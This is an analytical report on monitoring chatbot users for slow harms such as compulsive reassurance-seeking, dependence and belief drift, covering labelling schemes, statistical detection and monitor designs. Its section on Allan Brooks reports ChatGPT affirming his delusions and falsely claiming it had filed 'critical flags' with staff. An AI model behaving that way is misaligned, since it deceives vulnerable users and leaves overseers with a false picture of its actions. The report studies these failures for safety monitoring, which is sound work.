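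Nguyen and colleagues' category for trust applies to Ruth from the first night, because it includes asking for the AI's assessment as personal guidance. It would also apply to anyone else who asked about a symptom, and it has no levels that could show her getting worse. Their harm categories probably wouldn't apply, because her fear began with a twinge and the transcript would have to show that the chatbot had made the fear worse.

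The result under Anthropic's scheme could change if Ruth kept everything in one long chat. The scheme's definition of moderate reliance includes returning several times to the same issue within a day or a conversation, which she would do dozens of times. But its list of exclusions puts seeking reassurance under the delegation of decisions and value judgments. Ruth is delegating neither, since she is asking about a fact, and the guidance on value judgments excludes factual questions.

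The guidance also tells raters to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable, and to rate reliance as "none" if the user can function normally. Ruth never mentions what happens when she can't use the chatbot, so one careful rater could rate her reliance as "moderate" and another as "none". If she wrote that talking to the chatbot was the only thing that calmed her down, they would probably agree on "moderate".

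### What is easy to label and what matters

Replies are comparatively easy to label, because most of what a rater needs is in the text. The company can also act on the labels by retraining the model or blocking the reply. Akpinar and colleagues add that labelling replies limits the need to annotate users' sensitive messages.

But acceptable replies can still reinforce a loop, as the replies to Ruth do. Adding up labels over time doesn't solve this if the list leaves out the behaviour that matters. An accurate answer about muscle pain shows none of the eight risk factors, so ninety such answers would add up to zero. The list couldn't include "reassures the user again about a question it has already answered", because the researchers included only behaviours that a rater can identify from one reply.

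Outcome categories describe harms people care about, such as losing friends or no longer trusting a doctor. But assigning a case to one requires facts that a transcript usually lacks. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing how someone is doing with how they would be doing without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Even if Ruth's chat logs showed that she had stopped confiding in her friends, they couldn't show whether she would have stopped anyway.

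Surveys and trials can supply some of these facts, but they usually can't establish what caused one person's decline. Anthropic, with its "potential", and Microsoft, with its "risk factors", try to avoid this problem by rating the danger visible in the text. That is reasonable as long as nobody reports the number of risky conversations as the number of people harmed.

### Choosing a scheme

A company should choose a classification based on how it intends to use the labels. Output categories are best for deciding whether a model is fit for release, because the company can correct the replies that fail. A monitor has to label what users do over time to find those who might need a different kind of response. Showing that a product leaves people worse off requires measuring outcomes outside the chat.

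Anthropic's scheme is the best starting point for monitoring conversations among those compared here. It covers dependence and belief drift, has written rules and severity levels, and comes with prompts that other companies can reuse. A company with teenage users should add something like OpenAI's stricter thresholds for them.

Companies should be wary of comparing rates across schemes, because the same word can refer to different things. Anthropic treats attachment as an amplifying factor, OpenAI includes it in a disallowed type of reply, and Nguyen and colleagues classify it as a harm. The meanings of "displacement" differ even more, since Ifländer and colleagues use it for an AI that crowds out human relationships, while Nguyen and colleagues use it for redirecting feelings from one target to another.

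Any company that wants to detect looping will have to write its own category. It could define looping as a user asking, on at least ten days in a month, a question the chatbot has already answered, without adding new information. Ten is arbitrary, and clinicians should help set the number. The company should also have several people try the definition on real conversations before automating it. Nguyen and colleagues tested their own rules this way twice, on five transcripts, and discussed the disagreements each time.

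Ruth would meet this definition on night 11 if the company connected her nightly chats and she added nothing new before then. A student who asked the same revision question every evening would also meet it, so the label should describe a pattern of use rather than a harm.

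## Adding up weak signals: message, conversation, person or population

A monitor can learn almost nothing from one question Ruth asks about a twinge, but a good deal from ninety. Weak evidence adds up more slowly the more each new piece repeats earlier ones, and the amount of repetition differs between a message, a conversation, a person and a whole user base.

### A hundred weak messages

Suppose a classifier scores every message for signs of dependence, and affected users score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than unaffected ones. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of scores lie within one standard deviation of the average.) This gap is so small that a message from an affected user would outscore one from an unaffected user only 56% of the time.

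Averaging many messages helps because their random variation partly cancels out. If the messages are independent, meaning one message's score doesn't help predict the next, the gap after *n* messages is 0.2 × √n standard deviations. After 100 messages it is 2.0, and the affected user's average would be the higher of the two 92% of the time.

But one person's messages are not independent. Some people sound needy in everything they write, including requests for recipes, and averaging can't remove a habit that affects every message. If any two messages from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the gap becomes:

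0.2 × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Messages per person | Gap if independent | Gap if the correlation is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 0.05 between a person's messages is too weak to notice by reading them, but it makes 100 messages worth only about 17 independent ones. To catch 90% of affected users while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, a monitor needs a gap of about 3.6. Around 330 independent messages would produce that gap, but with a correlation of 0.05 it can never exceed 0.9, however much the person writes.

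One way around this is to add a different kind of evidence with different errors, such as a survey answer. Another is to compare people with their own past. If the correlation comes entirely from stable habits, subtracting a person's average over 100 earlier messages from their average over 100 recent ones removes the correlation and raises the gap from 0.82 to about 1.45. This only works if the earlier messages date from before the problem began.

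Signals cluster in real conversations. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on 705 conversations from users whose delusional spirals Moore and colleagues had studied. Once a chatbot had shown one of the risky behaviours, such as claiming emotions, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to repeat it in its next reply. Part of this increase is probably because some conversations are full of such behaviour and others have none. The clustering supports the researchers' proposal to add up detections over time, but ten detections in a row are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

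### Detecting a slow change

A monitor that checks each week's reading against a threshold forgets everything that happened before that week. Factories faced the same problem with machines that slip slowly out of adjustment, and statisticians developed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to solve it:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's reading, in standard deviations above the person's own normal level. The monitor adds it to the running total, S, and subtracts a small allowance, k, so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up. If S falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, h. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect.

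Take Tom, an invented user who slowly starts asking a chatbot to make his decisions. Each week, a monitor measures the share of his messages that ask for a verdict. Suppose that this share rises by 0.1 standard deviations a week and that k is 0.25. Leaving out random variation, the total grows like this:

| Week | Reading (x) | Reading minus allowance | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
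| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 4.05 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 8.45 |

With h set to 4, the alarm comes in week 11, when Tom's reading is still well within the range of an ordinary bad week. A monitor triggered only by a single reading three standard deviations above normal would not raise an alarm until week 30. Tom's real readings would vary from week to week, so either alarm could come weeks earlier or later.

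A higher threshold delays the alarm but makes false alarms rarer. The middle two columns below come from *XCHART Statement*, a manual page from the software company SAS, with each reading counted as one week. The last column follows from the second.

| Threshold (h) | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in catching a steady rise of 0.5 standard deviations | False alarms per week among a million unaffected users |
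|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 weeks | 13 weeks | About 13,000 |
| 8 | 737 weeks | 29 weeks | About 1,400 |
| 10 | 2,072 weeks | 37 weeks | About 480 |

One false alarm every 737 weeks, or about 14 years, would be excellent for a doctor watching one patient, but the same rate per user would give a company with a million users about 1,400 false alarms a week.

A more sophisticated method than CUSUM wouldn't catch slow harm much sooner. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys proofs that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the readings are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. When false alarms are rare, this delay is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the square of the shift. Making false alarms ten times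 rarer therefore adds a fixed number of weeks, but halving the shift makes the wait about four times as long. A company that wants to catch slow harm sooner needs more informative readings, for instance from a better classifier.

CUSUM is also the wrong tool for emergencies. In the textbook's comparison, a simple threshold detected a sudden jump of three standard deviations slightly faster than CUSUM did. But CUSUM detected a shift of half a standard deviation after 38 readings on average, against 155 for the threshold. A company should therefore run a monitor for slow change alongside its crisis classifier.

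Psychologists have tried tracking people's ratings of their own mood with a moving average that gives recent readings more weight, a method closely related to CUSUM. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* followed people who were coming off antidepressants. Most of those whose depression returned showed a rise in restlessness, compared with only a minority of those who stayed well. This is encouraging, but the participants had already begun reducing their medication when the researchers recorded their normal level. If someone was already getting worse by then, the method would be slower to detect any further decline.

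Chatbot monitors would often have this problem. Ruth asked about her heart every night from the first night, so her baseline would already include the loop, and a chart of her health questions would never rise. A chart of her distrust of her doctors might rise, because that did change.

Ordinary changes in a person's life can also look like warning signs. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) simulated daily mood ratings that depended on weekends and upsetting events as well as on depression. Adjusting for these influences produced warnings up to 16 days earlier, mostly when the influences were strong. But the adjusted methods produced more false alarms when the simulated records were sometimes wrong about which days had upsetting events. A chatbot company usually learns of a bereavement or a new diagnosis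 only if the user mentions it, so its records of such events would often be wrong.

The simulation also assumed that depression begins suddenly and that one day's mood doesn't carry over into the next. Real moods do carry over, so a bad fortnight can push up a running total much as a lasting change would. A company should therefore expect more false alarms than the SAS table suggests.

### When the problem is rare

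Suppose a weekly check correctly flags 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of unaffected ones (its specificity). Suppose also that 0.15% of users are affected, which is the share of weekly users that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among a million users:

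| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Cleared | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flags, 1,350 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 12%. For half the flags to be correct, the check would need a specificity of about 99.86%.

The base rate also depends on the unit of analysis. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages contain the same signs. If a classifier with the same error rates scored messages instead of people, about 3% of the messages it flagged would actually contain those signs.

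A test set can hide this. If a developer tests the same check on 500 affected and 500 unaffected users, 99% of its flags will be correct. Anyone judging a company's monitoring should ask what share of the test cases had the problem, then recalculate the percentage of correct flags using the problem's rate among real users.

The assumed 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity are generous. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of programs that predict these outcomes, mostly from health records. Sensitivity was 45% to 82% and specificity 91% to 95%, and the paper concluded that the programs were too inaccurate for screening. The illustrative check is 90 times as likely to flag an affected user as an unaffected one, but for the pooled programs this ratio was between 6.5 and 9.9. With a ratio of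 10 and a base rate of 0.15%, about 1.5% of flags would be correct. Predicting a future suicide attempt is probably harder than recognising dependence in a transcript, but nobody has shown that a monitor for slow harm can reach a ratio of 90.

### Checking the same people every week

Checking users repeatedly raises the chance of wrongly flagging them. If each weekly check wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users, and the errors are independent, 41% of those users will be flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). Suppose the same 1,500 people are affected all year. The monitor will almost certainly flag all of them, but it will also flag about 406,000 others, so fewer than one in 250 of the people flagged will be affected.

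The same thing happens in breast screening, with far fewer tests. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, about 4% of women had a false positive at their first visit and roughly 2% at each later one. Over ten visits, the estimated chance of at least one was 18.2%. That chance was 45.2% for women with a history of a lump and 17.2% for the rest.

Waiting for two flags in a row reduces wrong flags, but how much depends on whether errors are independent. If they are, only about 100 of the million users would be wrongly flagged in two given weeks, against 1,215 correctly flagged, and the positive predictive value would rise from 12% to 92%. But suppose a person wrongly flagged one week has a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged the next, because they still write in the same way. Then about 5,000 people would be wrongly flagged twice, and the positive predictive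 value would be only 20%.

The second case looks closer to reality. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes a system that reads a Reddit user's discussions one at a time and decides when to raise an alert for depression. In a validation set of 179 people, requiring three confident readings in a row instead of one reduced false alarms from 17 to 16. Nine people without depression scored above 0.90 throughout. The examples Chiu examined were people who wrote empathetically about depression, and more readings would only have increased the system's confidence in the wrong classification.

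That system caught 17 of the 20 people with depression in the set, and about half its alerts were correct. But 11% of the set had depression. At a base rate of 0.15% and the same error rates, about 1% of alerts would be correct.

A company can measure how persistent its errors are by counting how many different people its weekly check flags in a year. Since nearly all users are unaffected, a total near 41% of users would suggest that the illustrative check makes mostly independent errors. A total near 1% would suggest that it keeps flagging the same people, in which case fewer users would face needless interventions but would face them repeatedly.

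### Small shifts across everyone

Suppose an update makes a chatbot slightly warmer, and every user's dependence score rises by 0.1 standard deviations. No monitor could spot that rise in one person. But if the scores follow a bell curve and serious trouble begins three standard deviations above the old average, the number of people beyond that point rises by 38%, from 1,350 to 1,866 per million.

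The increase is so large because a bell curve falls steeply near its edge, where many people sit just below the cutoff. The increase would be 26% with a cutoff of two standard deviations and 52% with a cutoff of four. Real scores may not follow a bell curve this far out, so a company should count the people beyond its cutoff directly.

Studying the people who came to harm might never reveal the update as the cause. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that if everyone is equally exposed to something harmful, comparing sick people with healthy ones will only show who is most susceptible. A company that compared its dependent users with the others might find the dependent ones lonelier and blame loneliness, even though the update had affected everybody. To see the update's effect, the company would have to compare users who received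 it with users who didn't. With large groups, it could detect even a shift of 0.1.

A population's average doesn't show how a change is distributed. *The Idea of Uniform Change*, by Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian, questions the assumption that everyone moves with the average. If the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations, every user may have risen by that amount, or 2% of users may have risen by five standard deviations while nobody else changed. The second case would be much worse and would call for a different response.

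Harm can grow even when the average score doesn't change. If an update makes some users more dependent and others less, and the spread of scores grows by 10% around the same average, the number of users beyond the three-deviation cutoff more than doubles. Batista and Griffiths' model of sycophancy has this pattern. A company should track the spread of scores and the share of users beyond the cutoff as well as the average.

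### Which unit suits which harm

For belief drift, the conversation is the smallest unit worth scoring. *FIGS* (2026) tests models for sycophancy in conversations with five user turns. Only 6% of the failures that its AI judge cited were in the model's first reply. The judge quoted the clearest example of each failure, so milder signs may have come earlier, but a monitor that scored only first replies would miss nearly all of the cited failures.

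A single conversation may still be too short to reveal a slow harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports and found that people had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months. The harm may have developed in less time, and people who report harm aren't typical users. Even so, few people would keep a single conversation going for a year.

| Harm | Most suitable unit | What to track | Why the readings aren't independent |
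|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive looping | A person, across chats | Days on which an answered question returns | One health scare can produce weeks of questions |
| Dependence | A person, compared with their own past | Requests for verdicts and mentions of other people, plus survey answers | Personality and writing style affect every message |
| Belief drift | A conversation, then the person across chats | Growing certainty without new evidence | Each reply builds on the ones before it |
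| Any of these after a model update | The whole user population | The average, the spread and the share beyond a cutoff | The same news or holiday can affect many users at once |

Looping should be tracked with a count because it may already be under way when monitoring starts, as with Ruth. CUSUM suits dependence better because many people begin with ordinary use and change later. For both, a flag on one person will usually be wrong at realistic base rates, so it can justify a closer look or a gentle question but not a conclusion about that person.

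Errors matter less in population figures, because those that affect all users equally cancel out when a company compares two groups. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of people in both groups can still show that one version of a model produces more dependence than another. The comparison fails if one version changes how people write without changing how dependent they are. A warmer chatbot might lead users to write more warmly, and a classifier could mistake their politeness for attachment.

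## Monitoring a whole conversation and a person's history

In May 2025, a Canadian business owner named Allan Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He had no history of mental illness. His conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He gave up these beliefs after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

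Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts with his permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's messages were repeatedly flagged by OpenAI's own safety classifiers, which the company had published earlier that year as part of its research with MIT. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore) reports that more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

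These rates come from a single case that drew attention because it went badly, so they don't show how often ordinary conversations would trigger the same classifiers. If ChatGPT agreed with most users nearly as often, a rate of 85% would not distinguish Brooks's conversation from theirs. The rates also measure ChatGPT's messages, not how much Brooks's beliefs changed.

Adler ran the classifiers months after the conversation ended, so his results show that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but not that anyone at the company saw a warning and ignored it. Nolan quotes him as saying the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

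Brooks also asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. It falsely told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that OpenAI's staff would review the case. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not submit such flags. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about "a deeply troubling experience" that had harmed him psychologically. The team explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked them to escalate the case, they sent general advice about AI mistakes.

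To fix this, OpenAI needed software that added up the flags, a rule for how many were too many, and someone with the authority to act on them, none of which a better classifier would have provided.

### Four ways to use a person's history

Monitors that analyze more than a single message differ mainly in how much history they use. The table orders them from those that use one conversation to those that use everything a company knows about an account.

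| Design | What it uses | Cost | Delay | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Every message in one chat | High, and rises steeply if it rereads the chat often | Seconds before each reply, or up to a day if it runs overnight | Belief drift, or a question that returns within the chat | A new chat wipes out the history |
| Running state | The latest message and a few stored numbers | Low and steady | A few messages or many, depending on how clear the signs are | A gradual rise in signs the designers chose | It misses anything outside those signs |
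| Notes between chats | Short summaries of earlier chats | One summary for each relevant chat | Until the next chat | Signs spread over several chats | An error or omission affects later chats |
| Account score | Flags, counts and behaviour over weeks or months | Low for software, high for human reviewers | Days to months | Loops, and changes in a person's habits | New, shared or second accounts give a false picture |

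### A judge that reads the whole conversation

The simplest design is to give another language model the full conversation and ask it a question. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests this design for detecting parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments like those people form with television characters.

After every message from either side, the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, assessed whether the conversation so far showed a parasocial relationship. It did this five times for each message because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers then compared three thresholds for blocking the conversation.

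Claude also wrote the 30 test conversations, each 20 messages long. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a sycophantic chatbot without such a relationship, and ten showed neither.

| Positive judgments needed to block | Parasocial chats blocked | Sycophantic chats wrongly blocked | Other chats wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five ("tolerant") | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
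| At least three ("balanced") | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one ("conservative") | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The test included only 20 harmless conversations, and a judge that wrongly blocks 14% of such conversations would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them. The researchers also chose the best threshold using the same conversations they tested it on. And because the same model wrote and judged the conversations, it may have detected the parasocial relationships in them more easily than it would detect real ones.

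The test also provides little evidence about slow harm, because its parasocial conversations showed obvious signs early, unlike Ruth's first fifty nights. The judge detected every parasocial conversation within about three exchanges, once from an opening message in which the user called the chatbot "the only source I trust now".

Asking the judge five times reduces random variation but not errors it makes every time. Confusing sycophancy with attachment looks like one of these errors, since nine of the ten sycophantic conversations got at least one positive judgment. A company could deal with this by asking about each separately, because it would want to know about both.

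The method uses about ten times as many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, as an ordinary chatbot. In a very long conversation, frequent rereading becomes impractical. Suppose a million-word conversation consists of 10,000 messages of 100 words each, spread evenly over three weeks. Even if it judged only once per reading, a judge that reread everything after each message would process about five billion words, compared with 11 million if it reread everything once a day.

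A daily check would usually be soon enough for slow harm. A company could also ask the chatbot itself to assess the conversation, as Anthropic does to detect misuse. This should take less computation because the chatbot has already processed the text. But a chatbot that has agreed with someone for three weeks may be a poor judge of whether it should have. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

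Adler recommends nudging people to end long sessions and start new ones. This could help, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to endorse it again later in the same conversation. But a new chat also leaves the judge with no earlier messages to read, which is another limit of this design. A company that adopts the suggestion therefore needs a monitor that works across chats.

### Scores that carry over from one message to the next

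A monitor with a running state reads each message once and updates a few stored numbers. The cumulative sum is the simplest example. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more elaborate one, which tracks how far a conversation has moved from its original subject, what the user has obtained so far and whether the model's refusals are weakening. It is designed to detect people who try to manipulate a model over several messages. The paper scores a detector on how long it takes to raise the alarm as well as on whether it does, and this measure is also useful for slow harm.

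The running state depends on the detectors that supply it. Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors for their 14 overreliance behaviours on real conversations from companion apps, using three openly available models. Twelve of the behaviours had at least one detector that met the researchers' standard. The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, and more than 60% of those messages came from five conversations. The researchers conclude that companies should respond to recurring and compounding patterns instead of isolated signals.

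The detectors' flags would be less reliable in use than in testing, because one in five test messages contained the behaviour, a higher share than in real conversations. For example, "parasocial trust", the researchers' label for trusting the AI's personal advice, appeared in about 1.6% of users' messages. If a detector found 90% of these messages and was right in 90% of its flags in testing, only about 37% of its flags would be right at the real rate. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples in the test.

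The detectors could also use up to five messages that came after the one they were judging. A live monitor would have to wait for those messages or work without them. Waiting would be fine for detecting dependence, which develops over weeks, but not for changing the chatbot's next reply.

#### Estimating a stage that nobody can observe

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, use a running state to choose the chatbot's replies. They assume that every user is in one of five stages:

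1. The user treats the chatbot as a tool.
2. The user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
3. The user adapts their own behaviour to the social role it seems to play.
4. The user is emotionally attached, and the attachment extends into daily life.
5. The chatbot displaces human relationships.

The stage is a hidden state, which the system can't observe and has to infer from clues. A small language model checks each message for four clues: whether the user attributes an inner life to the chatbot, treats it as a social companion, confides something vulnerable, or describes the chatbot taking the place of other people. The system keeps a probability for each stage and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every message.

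In a simplified version with two stages, suppose the system estimates a 5% chance that a user is attached. Attached users mention cancelling plans in 30% of their messages, and other users in 3%.

| Message | Chance that the user is attached |
|---|---|
| Before any message | 5% |
| Mentions cancelling plans | 34% |
| Doesn't mention it | 28% |
| Mentions it again | 79% |

A monitor that judged the third message alone would put the chance at 34%, the same as after the first mention. With a running state, the estimate is higher after the second mention because the state still holds most of the evidence from the first.

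In the full model, the user can also change stage between messages, with a probability that depends on the user's susceptibility and the type of reply. The system chooses from five types of reply, ranging from reinforcing companionship to redirecting the user towards other people.

The "shield" in the title is a safety check on these choices. The system looks eight turns ahead and allows a type of reply only if some sequence of later replies would keep the chance of reaching stage five below a limit, such as 5%. This must hold under three slightly different models of how the user might react. The system then picks the allowed type that leaves open the most safe and useful ways to continue. With seven replies to plan, there are 78,125 possible sequences, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the answer without checking them all.

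In 30-turn conversations with simulated users, the system's best guess about the user's stage was wrong in 44% of turns when it used the history. It would have been wrong in 66% if it had used only the latest message.

Planning ahead helped only when redirecting people worked less well. When redirection worked well, 2.7% of simulated users reached stage five both with a planner that looked two replies ahead and with a filter that used only the latest message. When redirection was weaker, the figure was still 2.7% with the planner but 17.8% with a filter that used the history without planning ahead. The planner and this second filter were about equally helpful, according to scores that the researchers had assigned to each type of reply. If protective replies can't easily undo attachment, a company should avoid encouraging it.

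The simulation can't show how often any of this happens to real people. With a mixture of replies meant to resemble those of deployed chatbots, two thirds of the simulated users replaced their human relationships within 30 turns, which a real user could finish in an evening. Picano and Niyato chose the basic rate of escalation themselves, because no published study reports one. They also used a language model to write the messages for calibrating the clues. They tested the clue detection on 177 real messages, but the labels they treated as correct came from other language models. The safety limit holds only if real users behave like one of the three models, and Picano and Niyato write that testing this still requires data on real users over time.

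Even a perfect version would not help Ruth, because she never treats the chatbot as a friend and it would place her in stage one on all ninety nights. A company would need separate hidden states for looping and belief drift, since either can get worse without the person becoming attached.

### Notes carried between conversations

In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026), OpenAI introduced a way to carry warnings from one conversation to another. It is meant for requests that look innocent on their own but not alongside warning signs from an earlier chat.

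A model trained for safety reasoning writes what OpenAI calls a safety summary, a short factual note about the earlier conversation. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to respond to these notes by calming the situation, refusing to give dangerous details or suggesting something safer. The notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, and the company says it doesn't use them for general personalisation.

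Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context it should include and how long ChatGPT should use it. OpenAI says it keeps summaries "only for a limited time" but does not specify how long.

The company tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated cases, before and after the changes. It reports these improvements:

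| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The second row is more relevant to safety summaries, because within a single conversation ChatGPT can draw on the earlier messages directly. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% of cases, or from 60% to 90%. The company also designed the cases to be challenging, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT responds safely in everyday use.

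In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter more in a summary than in an ordinary reply because they can affect several later conversations. If a summary recorded a character's plan as the novelist's own, ChatGPT might respond too cautiously to the novelist's harmless questions for as long as the summary was kept, and the novelist might never learn why. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. It didn't publish how often the system creates a summary about someone who poses no risk.

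Safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said in May that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but didn't mention dependence or belief drift.

OpenAI's later announcements extend the use of a person's chat history only for violence. In October, OpenAI said that if someone's recent chats contained warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports. This design is close to what is needed to detect slow harm, but OpenAI has not announced that it will use it for that purpose.

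### A score for the whole account

An account score combines everything a company is willing to count about one user. It can include results from the other designs and behaviour that doesn't appear in any message, such as the time between visits.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account for a time after several such endings. A count of ended chats is a simple account score that is easy to explain to a user, but it grows only after a conversation has become alarming enough to end.

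OpenAI's age prediction is closer to what a monitor for slow harm would need. It uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, so no single message has to reveal the person's age. Constantin reports that it now keeps checking new signals. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error through an age verification company. A mistaken dependence score would be harder to correct, because there is no document that proves a person is not dependent on a chatbot.

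Calculating account scores takes little computation, but acting on them takes a lot of staff time if people have to read the conversations behind them. OpenAI's process for threats of violence uses structured criteria to assess the most serious cases and reserves the deepest investigation for a small number of them. Even so, Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing content it has to review. Dependence is probably far more common than planned violence, so such a team could not review every account with a high score.

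Parental alerts can fail even when the signs of harm are clear. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. The test can't show whether the system missed the signs or detected them and sent nothing. The accounts were also new, and a system that sends alerts only after a pattern emerges might respond differently to older ones. A parent, however, would reasonably expect an explicit message about suicide to trigger an alert.

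Account scores also assume that each person has one account and doesn't share it. If a couple share an account, one partner's exam revision could hide the other's nightly questions about a lump. Someone with two accounts could look like a moderate user of each. People also often use more than one company's products. Gemini helped Brooks begin to doubt ChatGPT, but Ruth could just as easily take her question to a second chatbot whenever the first stopped reassuring her, and neither company would know.

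### Adapting these designs to slow harm

The designs work best together, because the cheap ones can decide when to run the expensive one. A monitor for slow harm could work like this:

1. After each conversation, a small model fills in a short form instead of writing a free summary. The form records whether the user asked something the chatbot had already answered, brought new information, asked for a verdict or expressed more certainty than before.
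2. Software updates a separate running total for looping, dependence and belief drift.
3. When a total passes its threshold, a judge model reads the forms and the relevant conversations in full.
4. If the judge confirms the pattern, the system starts a response that the company has planned in advance.

Suppose a company has a million users, each with 20,000 words of conversation a month. If 1% of users pass a threshold, the judge reads 200 million words a month instead of 20 billion. The judge should preferably be a different model from the one that fills in the forms, or it may repeat the first model's mistakes.

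Ruth's forms for the five nights might look like this:

| Night | Has the chatbot already answered this? | New information | Doubts about her doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A twinge when she lies down | None |
| 23 | Partly | A normal heart tracing | Wonders if the test missed something |
| 51 | Yes | None | None |
| 74 | Partly | Two doctors advise against another scan | Questions their advice |
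| 90 | No | None | Assumes that they leave something out |

Night 51 adds to the looping total, but nights 23 and 74 shouldn't, because a new test result or a doctor's advice is a good reason to ask again. Ruth asks a new question on night 90, so a monitor that only counted repeats would miss it. That night should count toward the belief drift total, since she has become more suspicious without learning anything new. The totals would depend mostly on the other 85 nights.

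OpenAI's safety summaries could provide the basis for such a system, but the company would have to change several things about them.

The first is when the system writes a note. OpenAI creates safety summaries for rare, high-risk situations, but slow harm has no such moment to trigger one. By the time a conversation looked serious enough, the early evidence would be gone. The system would therefore have to fill in forms about a great many ordinary conversations, which raises much stronger privacy objections. A company could store less data by keeping only the form's short answers and deleting the topic once a total had gone back to zero.

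Notes would also have to be kept long enough to show a change. A rule that defines looping as ten repeated questions in a month needs at least a month of notes. Ruth's suspicion grew over the 67 nights between the normal tracing and her last question, so a system that deleted its notes after 30 days would never compare the two. Detecting dependence may require even older notes, because the monitor needs a record of what the person was like before.

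A safety summary records something a user wrote, such as a threat. Notes for monitoring dependence would also need to show some things a user has stopped doing. For example, a monitor can detect that a user no longer mentions her friends only if the notes include the earlier mentions.

ChatGPT would also have to use the notes differently. A warning about violence from an earlier chat gives it a reason to be more cautious and withhold details, but extra caution could make Ruth's looping worse. A useful note for her would record that the chatbot had already answered the question and that she had brought nothing new. The chatbot could then remind her of the earlier answer without repeating the whole reassurance.

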